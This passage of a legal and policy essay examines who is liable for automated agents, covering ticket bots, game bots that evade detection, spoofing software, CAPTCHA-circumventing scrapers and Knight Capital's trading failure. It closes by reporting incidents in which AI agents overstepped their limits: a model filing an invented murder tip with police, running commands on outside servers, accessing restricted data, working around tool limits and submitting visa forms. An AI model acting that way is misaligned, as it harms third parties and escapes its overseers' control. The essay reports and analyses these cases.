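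RMG argued that its clients did not harm Ticketmaster, because they paid full price and the same fees as everyone else. Collins answered that Ticketmaster was losing the public's goodwill. Some customers suspected it of working with the scalpers, and the attorneys general of Missouri and Arkansas had begun investigating its sales practices. RMG also said that an injunction would put it out of business. Collins gave that no weight, since the business was probably unlawful, but she made Ticketmaster post a $300,000 bond, after Ticketmaster had proposed $1,000 and RMG $10 million.

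The order barred RMG from making, supplying or using programs that get past Ticketmaster's controls. It also barred RMG from using what it had learned on the site to write such programs, from copying pages beyond what the terms allowed, and from helping anyone buy tickets for resale.

### MDY v. Blizzard

Three years later, the Ninth Circuit undercut Collins's copyright reasoning in a case about a computer game. MDY Industries sold Glider, a bot that plays the early levels of *World of Warcraft* unattended. MDY sold about 120,000 licenses, and players ran the bot on their own computers. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned bots in its terms and introduced Warden, a program that checks players' computers for bots. MDY reworked Glider to evade Warden, advertised that it could do so, and sold extra protection against detection for $5 a month.

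The court rejected Blizzard's claim that players infringed its copyright by using Glider and that MDY was liable for helping them. A player who uses a bot breaks a promise to Blizzard, but that is copyright infringement only if the promise concerns one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distributing the game. Otherwise a software company could turn any behavior it disliked into infringement by banning it in the license. Because the players hadn't infringed, MDY could not be secondarily liable.

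Ticketmaster's ban on automated devices looks like the same sort of promise, and a court today would probably not treat breaking it as copyright infringement. But the terms also limited the copies of its pages that visitors could make, so part of the copyright claim against RMG might survive.

MDY still lost under the DMCA. The court held that Warden controlled access to the live game, meaning the sights and sounds a player encounters while moving through it, and that MDY had trafficked in a tool for getting past Warden. It also held that Blizzard did not have to connect the tool to any infringement. Another appeals court had required such a connection in an earlier case over a garage door opener, and Collins had applied that stricter test. The result in *MDY* is odd, because a copyright statute made the seller of the bot liable although its users had infringed nothing. But it means a platform's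 case against a toolmaker doesn't have to depend on what the customers did.

Blizzard also claimed that MDY had wrongly induced players to break their contracts. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law did not preempt this claim and sent it back for trial. Amazon or eBay could try the same claim against the maker of a shopping agent. The platform would have to show that the maker knew about the ban on agents, meant users to break it, and caused a loss.

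### The programmer who worked for Sarao

Navinder Sarao was a London trader whose spoofing allegedly contributed to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes. In 2011 he hired Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, to write a custom trading program for $24,200.

Sarao wanted a "back-of-the-book" function. Exchanges commonly fill the oldest orders at a given price first, and the function kept his large orders last in line, where they were least likely to trade before he cancelled them. A trader who wants an order filled normally tries to be first in line. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and testified against Thakkar in April 2019.

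Sarao's testimony both helped and hurt the government's case. According to Perkins Coie, he testified that Thakkar had drafted a contract saying Sarao did not want to be "hit" (filled) on certain orders. The two had also discussed a function that would cancel those orders as soon as they began to fill, much like the rule in Coscia's program. Sarao was confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to understand the purpose. But he conceded that they had never agreed to spoof the market and had never discussed a particular trade. Thakkar's defense was that he wasn't a trader, had never met Sarao in person, and had only passed the specifications to his programmers.

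Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because the government hadn't shown an agreement. He let the jury consider two counts of aiding and abetting, though two defense lawyers reported in Bloomberg Law that he called that case "thin." He had also refused to instruct the jury on willful blindness, which would have let it convict if Thakkar had thought it highly probable that Sarao would use the software to spoof. The jury deadlocked, and Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019) says that ten of the twelve jurors reportedly favored acquittal. The prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

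Thakkar's lawyer compared him to a salesman whose customer later uses a phone in a drug deal. The comparison is too generous, since Thakkar's company built the program to Sarao's specifications. A better point for the defense was that the company got the same fee however much Sarao made. Perkins Coie puts Sarao's profit from the program at over $1 million, and the lawyers in Bloomberg Law put his illegal profits at more than $13 million.

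The CFTC had brought its own case against Thakkar and Edge, and Rosen (2020), in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*, describes the settlement. Edge agreed to give up its $24,200 fee and pay a penalty of twice that amount, for a total of $72,600. It could no longer keep or sell the program and had to stay out of programming for futures trading for two years, although it was already winding down. The CFTC permanently dropped its claims against Thakkar.

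The consent order's finding that Edge knew Sarao planned to spoof is weak evidence of what happened, because it closely follows the CFTC's complaint and no jury had accepted it. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the dismissal of the claims against Edge's president, since a company can only know things through its people. For a company that is closing anyway, settling for $72,600 may well be cheaper than going to trial.

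### The Supreme Court on general services

Two later Supreme Court decisions protect companies whose customers misuse a general service. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which a gunman killed 39 people. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting ISIS, which had used their sites to recruit and raise money. The relatives said the companies knew this and did too little to stop it, and that the companies' software recommended ISIS content.

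The court unanimously ruled for the companies. Aiding and abetting requires consciously and culpably taking part in another's wrong, and the companies had treated ISIS like their billions of other users. The more a company helps with a particular wrong, the less proof of its knowledge or intent a court may need to hold it liable, but a company that is barely involved must have meant the wrong to succeed. The court left open whether a company could be liable for providing an ordinary service in an unusual way or selling something especially dangerous.

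In March 2026 the court went further on copyright. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, after a monitoring firm sent it more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who shared music illegally. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), an appeals court agreed that Cox was liable for supplying a service it knew customers would use to infringe, but ordered a new decision on damages.

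The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a provider is liable only if it "affirmatively induc[ed] the infringement" or "sold a service tailored to infringement," as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026). Cox had done neither. All nine justices agreed on the result, but SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) records that Justices Sotomayor and Jackson did not join the majority's opinion.

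The law professor Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, thinks the *Cox* majority seems to have rejected the older rule that knowledge plus a material contribution is enough for secondary liability. Collins relied on that kind of rule in 2007 when she quoted a treatise's statement that "[m]erely providing the means for infringement may be sufficient." After *Cox*, a platform suing a toolmaker like RMG would have to show that the toolmaker encouraged copying or built its product for copying. RMG built its product to buy tickets and hide who was buying them, which isn't quite the same as building it for copying.

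Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* (2026) suggests that the decision could also help generative AI services. But the decision doesn't cover contracts, fraud or spoofing, and it didn't settle when a company is vicariously liable. It also doesn't protect a company that breaks the DMCA's separate ban on trafficking in circumvention tools.

### Two suits over the same scraping tool

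Plaintiffs now rely mainly on that ban when they sue companies that sell scraping tools. SerpApi, a company of about 42 people, runs automated Google searches and sells the results. Google and Reddit have sued it for getting past SearchGuard, a system Google launched in January 2025. SearchGuard sends a visitor's browser a small test, which an ordinary browser passes without the user noticing. Google alleges that SerpApi disguised its searches as human ones, and that when one machine passed the test, SerpApi shared the resulting pass with others.

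Google has done badly in its case. In July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the part about ordinary search results, because links and facts have no copyright for SearchGuard to protect. Some results also display licensed material, such as photographs. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) explains that for those results she relied on *MDY*, under which a control counts only if the copyright owner installed or authorized it. Google hadn't described what its licenses allowed.

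Google lost again on November 9, and the judge gave it until November 30 to file another version of its claims or lose the case for good, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*. Schwartz stresses that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

However, she accepted that disguised browsers, rotating internet addresses and CAPTCHA solving can count as circumvention, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She also held that a company can violate the ban by offering a circumvention service, even if it never sells the underlying software. A toolmaker therefore can't avoid the ban by keeping its program on its own servers and selling only the results.

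Reddit has got further in New York, where a judge let its main DMCA claims go ahead. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accused SerpApi, two other scraping vendors and Perplexity of "industrial-scale, unlawful circumvention" to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that anyone can read. The judge compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors.

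The two courts disagree about whether Google had permission to install SearchGuard. The New York judge found it plausible that Reddit had authorized Google to install it, given Reddit's agreements with its users and with Google. Gonzalez Rogers decided that the Reddit license, as Google described it, didn't show that the copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard. Reddit wrote some of the posts itself, which may help Reddit's case, but the decisions are hard to reconcile.

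The New York ruling also distinguishes the toolmaker from its customer. Loeb & Loeb explain that the ban on trafficking covers SerpApi, which supplies the tool, while a separate ban on circumvention covers Perplexity, which allegedly used it. Perplexity set the terms of the searches and, according to the complaint, "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself." Perplexity is the customer here but the toolmaker in Amazon's case.

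### What counts against a toolmaker

The older cases and a general-purpose agent compare as follows:

| | RMG | MDY | Edge and Thakkar | A lab's general agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | for buying tickets | for playing one game | custom, for one trader | for almost any task |
| Marketing | promised to avoid blocks | promised to avoid detection | no part in the case | usually everyday tasks |
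| Knowledge | knew Ticketmaster was blocking such programs | knew Blizzard banned bots | disputed | knows that some customers will misuse it |
| Hosting | disputed | players' computers | not an issue | the lab's servers |
| Continuing help | staff helped clients get past controls | updates to avoid Warden | refined the program with Sarao | the model chooses each step |
| Outcome | preliminary injunction | liable for trafficking | no conviction, $72,600 settlement | undecided |

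RMG and MDY were hurt most by their own marketing, because it proved what their products were for and what the companies knew. RMG could hardly present its product as an ordinary browser when its website promised that brokers would never get blocked.

A custom product is more ambiguous. The maker has one customer to understand and a specification to read, so ignorance is less believable. But the criminal case against Edge's president failed even though Edge built the most specialized product of the three. The prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what he knew, whereas Ticketmaster needed only to show that it would probably win.

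Continuing help makes it harder for a toolmaker to claim it didn't know how customers used its program. A company that sells a program and has no further contact with the buyers may not know. But Kovach testified that RMG's representatives helped him get past Ticketmaster's security, and MDY had to study Warden to avoid it.

None of these cases was decided on the basis of hosting. Hosting matters because the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity partly on the ground that only the user's browser contacted Amazon.

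### A general-purpose agent on the lab's own servers

Suppose a lab sells a general agent that runs entirely on its servers. A ticket broker gives the agent ten accounts and tells it to buy 40 seats for a concert with a four-ticket limit. The agent spreads the orders across the accounts, solves a CAPTCHA and gets the seats.

*Taamneh* protects the lab if it knows only that some brokers do this. That could change if Ticketmaster writes to the lab and identifies the broker's account. In a copyright case, 160,000 notices were not enough to make Cox liable. Outside copyright law, a specific warning could matter much more, because Cox only supplied its subscribers with a connection, while the lab's model picks the broker's accounts and fills in the forms. If the lab keeps serving the broker after the letter, it is giving substantial help to someone it has good reason to think is breaking the law.

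That argument works only if the law covers those who help others break it. The BOTS Act doesn't mention aiding and abetting, and in 1994 the Supreme Court refused to read it into a securities law that didn't mention it either. The FTC might therefore have to argue that the lab itself got past the purchase limit. Hosting the agent would support this argument, since the lab's machines sent every request. The New York judge's reasoning about Perplexity supports this only in part, because Perplexity allegedly set the terms of the searches and also ran them. With a cloud agent, the broker sets the terms and the lab runs the searches.

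The broker's instruction passes through the lab's servers, but probably nobody at the lab has read it. If the lab's monitoring software flags the request and an employee lets the task continue, the lab is in a worse position than a competitor that never checked, so labs have a reason not to check. The doctrine of willful blindness is meant to remove that reason by treating people as if they knew what they deliberately avoided finding out. But it applies only if they strongly suspected the particular fact, and a lab with millions of customers can usually say it suspected nothing about this one.

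A lab can be vicariously liable for a wrong it didn't know about if it could have stopped the wrong and profits from it. The lab can stop any task on its servers, so its liability depends on whether it profits. The appeals court in *Cox* had rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. A lab that charges by usage earns more when a broker runs the agent all night, but it earns just as much from a night of lawful use, so it can fairly argue that it isn't profiting from the misuse in particular.

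A lab faces more risk under the DMCA if it has specifically trained its agent to defeat CAPTCHAs, or advertises that the agent can. The ban covers parts of a product as well as whole products, so a platform could sue over that one feature of a general agent. The platform would still have to show that the CAPTCHA protects copyrighted work. Damages start at $200 for each act of circumvention. SerpApi calculated that Google's figures would make it liable for at least $7.06 trillion, an absurd sum for a company with revenue of a few million dollars. Even a million acts would cost a lab at least $200 million. An agent that gets past a CAPTCHA merely because it reads images well is a harder case, since the lab would have built that skill for many other purposes.

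General agents raise a different problem. The lab's product is general, but a trader who asks it to write Sarao's program gets custom software. Prosecutors could bring Thakkar to trial because someone who understood trading had discussed the specifications with Sarao. If a model writes the same function, nobody at the lab has had that discussion, so a prosecutor could not accuse anyone there of knowing what it was for. The trader remains liable for spoofing, but there is no longer a programmer who might have refused the job or, like Park, testified about it.

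### Can RMG and Amazon v. Perplexity both be right?

Goldman raised this question in his comments on McCarthy's post. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued RMG's customers instead of RMG. Or perhaps the RMG case suggests that Amazon should win against Perplexity on some other claim. Goldman says the facts about RMG are still unclear, but he always understood that brokers ran the software and RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks. Perplexity's servers, by contrast, never contacted Amazon.

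The two outcomes conflict less than they seem to. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on anti-hacking law in Perplexity's case, while Collins based her injunction on copyright, the DMCA and contract, and granted no relief on the anti-hacking claims. She thought RMG had probably accessed Ticketmaster's computers without permission, but there was strong reason to believe that RMG's own staff had visited the site.

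Amazon could use some of that reasoning to argue that Perplexity's engineers must have tested Comet on Amazon, so they knew and agreed to its terms. As in Blizzard's case, it could also argue that Perplexity induced customers to break their contracts, since Perplexity knew that Amazon objected. For both claims, Amazon would have difficulty showing a loss from sales it was paid for, and it has no equivalent of Ticketmaster's angry fans.

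The most damaging fact for Perplexity is that a new version of Comet got past Amazon's barrier within a day. MDY did much the same when Warden appeared. A trafficking claim over the Comet update would still face the problems that Google has so far failed to overcome. Amazon's pages mix prices and other facts with photographs and descriptions, many of them supplied by sellers. Amazon would therefore have to show that the barrier protects copyrighted work and that the copyright owners authorized the barrier. Perplexity could also argue that most people use Comet for other things.

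Both results can be right, though some of Collins's reasoning was wrong. RMG sold brokers a way to take scarce seats and avoid getting caught, while Perplexity sells a general assistant that sometimes shops on sites whose owners don't want it there. A court could stop RMG from selling its tool without treating every web page a broker opened as a copyright infringement.

Goldman thinks courts could reconcile the cases by looking closely at what each toolmaker does for its users and holding it responsible once it crosses some line, but where that line falls is not yet clear. He expects inconsistent rulings and expensive defenses. That seems likely for cloud agents if liability depends entirely on how much control is too much. Advertising that promises to beat a site's controls, or an update written to get past a particular block, would be much easier for a court to identify and for a toolmaker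 to avoid.

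## Supervision duties: fault without intent in automated trading

Financial regulators in the United States and Europe require firms to control the trading programs they run, and brokers to control the orders that customers send through them. A broker that fails to look at those orders is already in violation, so it can't excuse itself by saying that it knew of no wrongdoing, as an AI lab that never looks at what its customers' agents do usually can. A regulator enforcing these duties has to show only that the firm lacked reasonable controls, whereas prosecutors in a spoofing case have to prove intent. The best-known failure, at the American trading firm Knight Capital, involved no dishonesty.

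### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, took in customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, later traced how the system failed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives this sequence:

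1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of SMARS called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter to tell it when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
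4. From July 27 Knight copied the new code to SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
5. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
6. At 9:30 the market opened. On the eighth server the new orders woke up Power Peg, which had no counter and kept trading after it had filled them.

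In 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account. Knight had given that account a $2 million limit but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

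Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency. Its technology staff searched for the fault while the system went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million for every minute of the fault. In 37 stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

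In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings but had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost, and it went to the US Treasury rather than to the investors who had got worse prices.

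The order calls Knight's violations "willful," which in US securities law means only that a person "knows what he is doing," even if they don't know that it breaks a rule. Knight met that standard because it meant to run its trading system.

### What the market access rule requires

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced the rule, formally 15c3-5, six months after the flash crash. It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers send orders through their connection. Its main requirements are:

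- Automated checks must be able to block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also look for orders with an absurd price or size, and for apparent duplicates.
- The broker must have controls reasonably designed to keep its trading within all the other regulations that apply.
- The broker, not the customer, must control these checks.
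- The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The third requirement has a narrow exception. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* explains that a broker may hand over specific regulatory checks only to a client that is a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account.

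The controls have to be "reasonably designed," so the standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability. A broker with sensible controls has not necessarily broken the rule if a freak error occurs. A broker can also break the rule before anything goes wrong. The SEC found that Knight had been in violation since July 2011, more than a year before the loss. The chief executive's certificate was also a violation, because it said that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. Nobody had intended the wording, and the chief executive hadn't noticed it.

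Most of Knight's checks examined orders before they reached SMARS, but the bad orders began in SMARS. Comparing the orders that left the system with those that had entered it would have exposed the fault. Likewise, checking a user's instruction to an LLM agent is no substitute for checking the purchase the agent is about to make.

### More detailed rules in Europe

In the EU, Article 17 of MiFID II, the main law on securities trading, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have effective controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out what those are. Several of them match Knight's mistakes closely:

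| What happened at Knight | What RTS 6 requires |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the new code on the servers | Someone chosen by senior management reviews each important change, and the firm records who made it and who approved it |
| Nobody retested Power Peg | Tests away from the live market, to make sure an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" |
| Power Peg repeated its trades without limit | After a set number of repeated trades, the system switches itself off until a designated employee restarts it |
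| Staff didn't read the warning emails | Alerts within five seconds, with both the trader in charge and an independent risk team watching |
| The system kept sending orders while staff looked for the fault | A "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all unfilled orders |

The automatic switch-off would probably have helped Knight most. Cancelling unfilled orders would not have undone the millions of trades it had already made. RTS 6 separately requires a firm to be able to shut down the algorithm itself.

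RTS 6 also makes it easier to trace responsibility within a firm, which must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client behind every order. In the United States, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page refers to a requirement that individuals who design or significantly modify trading algorithms register with FINRA. That requirement covers people who work for FINRA's member firms, so it wouldn't apply to an outside programmer like Thakkar.

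A firm that buys its software from someone else remains fully responsible for meeting the rules and has to know enough about the software to do so. A bank that builds a trading agent on another company's language model therefore can't avoid responsibility to its regulator by blaming that company for the model.

Brokers that give clients direct electronic access to a market must also run every client order through limits that only the broker can change, give each client an identification code, and review a client's systems before accepting the client. If the client will use third-party trading software, the broker must ensure that the software has its own equivalent checks. But these access rules are for professional traders and generally don't cover ordinary brokerage apps.

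Britain kept the rules when it left the EU, and the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017) contains the section on testing and approval.

### The fight over source code

The CFTC, the US futures regulator, tried to go further in 2015, when it proposed Regulation Automated Trading. The rule would have made more algorithmic traders register and required detailed risk controls. According to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal; Proposes Principles-Based Electronic Trading Risk Framework*, its most controversial part would have required firms to keep the source code of their trading strategies in repositories that CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court.

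Trading firms treat their code as one of their most valuable secrets, and they fought the proposal. The CFTC received 54 comment letters on the first version and 19 more after a public meeting, all of which expressed concern. It published a revised version in 2016 and received 27 more letters. In June 2020 it voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), a report from FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

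The commissioners explained their votes in the Federal Register (2020). Chairman Heath Tarbert complained that the proposal would have "frozen in time" a list of controls drawn up in 2015. Brian Quintenz called the attempt to get source code without a subpoena "likely unconstitutional." Dan Berkovitz, who voted against the withdrawal, accepted that some parts "may have been a bridge too far" but thought others were worth keeping.

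In its place the CFTC proposed three principles and finalized them that December. They apply to futures exchanges, not to trading firms. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must check all electronic orders before they trade, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Rostin Behnam voted against the proposal because it seemed to require nothing that exchanges weren't already doing.

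The dispute matters less for LLM agents than for conventional trading programs. Coscia's code would have been worth reading because it contained his rules for cancelling orders. An agent's code shows which tools it can use and what limits it has, but the model chooses each order, and an examiner could learn little from its billions of numerical settings. The instruction, the model version and a log of what the agent saw and did would be more useful. Firms may resist handing those over too, since an instruction can contain a trading strategy. But a regulator can ask for the log of a single afternoon of suspicious trading, which reveals much less than a firm's entire code.

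### What regulators have said about AI agents

FINRA has been the most specific. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, published in January 2026, its chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert, wrote that brokerage firms were beginning to explore several kinds of agents, including some that execute trades. He warned that their reasoning can be hard to trace and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors. He added that his post created no new rules and that FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's oversight report for 2026, had likewise only raised points to consider, such as where a person should oversee an agent and how to track its actions.

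The next report, published on December 7, 2026, made more specific suggestions. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), they include narrow access to the firm's systems, detailed logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. FINRA also suggested keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier.

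An agent without access to trading systems can't trade, and Robinhood had announced its own trading agent only in September. FINRA's suggestions seem mainly to cover agents that firms use in their own work, so they may not apply to a customer's agent, even though an agent is no more reliable when the instruction comes from a customer.

In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing for the national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* notes that the briefing is not binding and that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI. ESMA still expects firms to cover AI in their yearly self-assessments. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* adds that ESMA worries about firms that don't realize they are using algorithms embedded in an outside provider's system.

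ESMA also wants firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Firms should watch for small changes that add up to a large, untested one, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. That could easily happen to a firm that rents a language model, because the developer may update the model while the firm's own code stays the same. The firm can ask for a fixed version and test each new one before switching to it.

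The SEC does not appear to have written a separate rule for trading agents, and it may not need one for the basic checks, because the market access rule applies to an order whatever software produced it. The SEC's closest recent statement is its list of examination priorities for 2027. Examiners will look at fee conflicts, complex products and "super intelligence threats," according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026).

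### Which controls carry over to LLM agents

When a customer's LLM agent buys shares on an exchange, a licensed broker has to send the order there. The broker may be the customer's own or, as is common for small investors' orders, a larger firm like Knight. Robinhood's terms make customers responsible for their agents' trades, but that doesn't relieve any broker of its duties under the market access rule.

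The rule mainly protects the market and the broker's finances, though, so its protection for the customer is limited. Suppose a customer with $5,000 and no borrowing gives an agent Robinhood's sample instruction to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% in a day. If the agent gets stuck and repeats the order, a check for duplicates may stop it, and the credit limit should stop it at $5,000. If the agent buys the wrong company's shares, in a normal amount and at a normal price, these checks probably won't catch the mistake, because the order poses no apparent risk to the market or the broker.

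A shopping agent could have most of the same controls, but they would work less well:

| Control in trading | Counterpart for a shopping agent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit held by the broker | Spending cap held by the bank or card company | The bank sees the price but not what the user asked for |
| Switch-off after repeated trades | Pause after a few purchases until the user approves more | Users may approve without looking |
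| Records of orders and software changes | Log of the instruction, the pages, the clicks and the model's version | Many toolmakers don't offer detailed logs |
| Means of cancelling all orders | Stop button | Cannot undo a completed purchase |
| Identification code for each client | Signal telling the site that an agent is acting, and for whom | The site may use it to shut the agent out |

The spending cap is probably the most useful of these, if it is enforced outside the model. An instruction not to spend more than $200 is part of the model's input, so the model can misread it, and hidden text on a web page may override it. A $200 cap on the card applies whatever the model does, and would have blocked the $380 order for two chairs in the earlier example.

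Requiring agents to identify themselves causes more trouble. Exchanges can identify the firms that trade on them, but US and EU law limits how far they can discriminate among those firms. Amazon has no comparable duty to let shopping agents in. A law that only required identification would therefore give online platforms a power over their customers' software that exchanges don't have over traders.

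The biggest gap is that no licensed firm has to check a shopping agent's order before it reaches the website. The bank sees a payment and the shop an order, but only the toolmaker is likely to see both the user's instruction and the steps the agent took, at least if the agent runs in the toolmaker's cloud. If someone runs an openly published model on their own computer, perhaps nobody else sees either.

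Lawmakers could give cloud toolmakers duties like a broker's, requiring them to test their agents, keep logs and enforce limits. A regulator could then fine a toolmaker for having no controls, even if nobody there knew about a particular misuse. A toolmaker could no longer reduce its legal risk by not looking for misuse, as it may be able to under the rules on secondary liability.

But a broker is an effective checkpoint because an exchange accepts orders only from approved firms. Anyone can send a request to a public website, so an operator who dislikes a licensed toolmaker's limits can use another tool. Payments are the nearest equivalent, since most online purchases go through a bank or card company that is already regulated. Payment checks would not stop an agent that scrapes pages or books free restaurant tables.

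### Objections on cost and box-ticking

Many of the firms that opposed Regulation Automated Trading said its benefits would not justify its costs and that different firms would run overlapping checks on the same order. Quintenz argued that exchanges and trading firms already had good reasons of their own to prevent disruptions.

Knight's case counts against that argument. The firm had a strong incentive to avoid losing $460 million, and it had already had a smaller loss as a warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether others had similar weaknesses. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented the 2012 failure. That is easier to say afterwards, because a firm can't know in advance which of many possible checks will matter.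 Still, a double-check is a small thing to expect of a firm that handled a tenth of the market.

Cost is a better objection when the operator is small. RTS 6 adjusts many of its duties to the "nature, scale and complexity" of a firm's business, but even a reduced version would be absurd for someone using an agent to buy shoes. The duties would have to fall on toolmakers and payment companies, and large labs could absorb the expense more easily than small ones. Lawmakers could limit the burden by tying the duties to what an agent can do, since an agent that only reads web pages needs fewer controls than one that can spend money.

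The other common complaint is that supervision rules produce paperwork. Behnam asked whether the CFTC's new principles were "anything more than creating a box to check." Knight's record supports this complaint. Its compliance department concluded in 2011 that the firm satisfied the market access rule, largely by listing the firm's existing controls and confirming that they worked. The assessment didn't cover what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Eight senior employees signed statements supporting the chief executive's certificate. When the failure happened, the rule had been in force for a year and Knight still lacked the controls that would have stopped the malfunction.

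The SEC treated the shallow reviews as violations in their own right, so a firm can't satisfy the rule just by producing documents. But the SEC acted only after the loss. It would be better to favor duties that an outsider can test. For example, RTS 6 requires a yearly pass-or-fail trial at twice the highest message volume of the past six months. An examiner could similarly give a shopping agent a $200 cap and try to make it spend $380.

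Specific tests can become outdated, as Tarbert feared, so a regulator has to keep revising them. Broad principles need revising too. Berkovitz pointed out that futures exchanges already had a general duty to maintain risk controls, and the CFTC still thought it needed three more principles to explain what that duty meant for electronic trading.

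## When an LLM agent breaks a rule nobody told it to break

Coscia wanted his programs to cancel the large orders, and Wiseguy's owners wanted their bots to seize blocks of seats. Nobody at Knight wanted the trades, but investigators could trace them to old code on one server. But in a series of incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, LLM agents had broken rules although nobody had asked them to, and there was no faulty line of code to find.

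### A false tip in a murder case

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page gave no description of the killer, and the model had not seen anyone.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip during an automated test. Anthropic had asked it to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, but most people given them would still have known not to invent evidence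 about a murder.

Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7, 81 days after Claude submitted it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

It is hard to say who broke the law. In Pennsylvania it is a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offense while knowing one has none. A person who typed that tip would have committed that crime, but nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, and a court can't convict a model. A civil claim would be difficult for a different reason, because the message was in a spam folder and caused the police almost no loss until they had to look for it.

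### Other incidents during testing

Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases from its tests and its staff's use of Claude. Models had also run commands on an outside server, accessed data that its owners had restricted, and got around the limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic says these cases had "minimal real-world impact." It describes most of them as "persistence," where a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping.

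In another case, a test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

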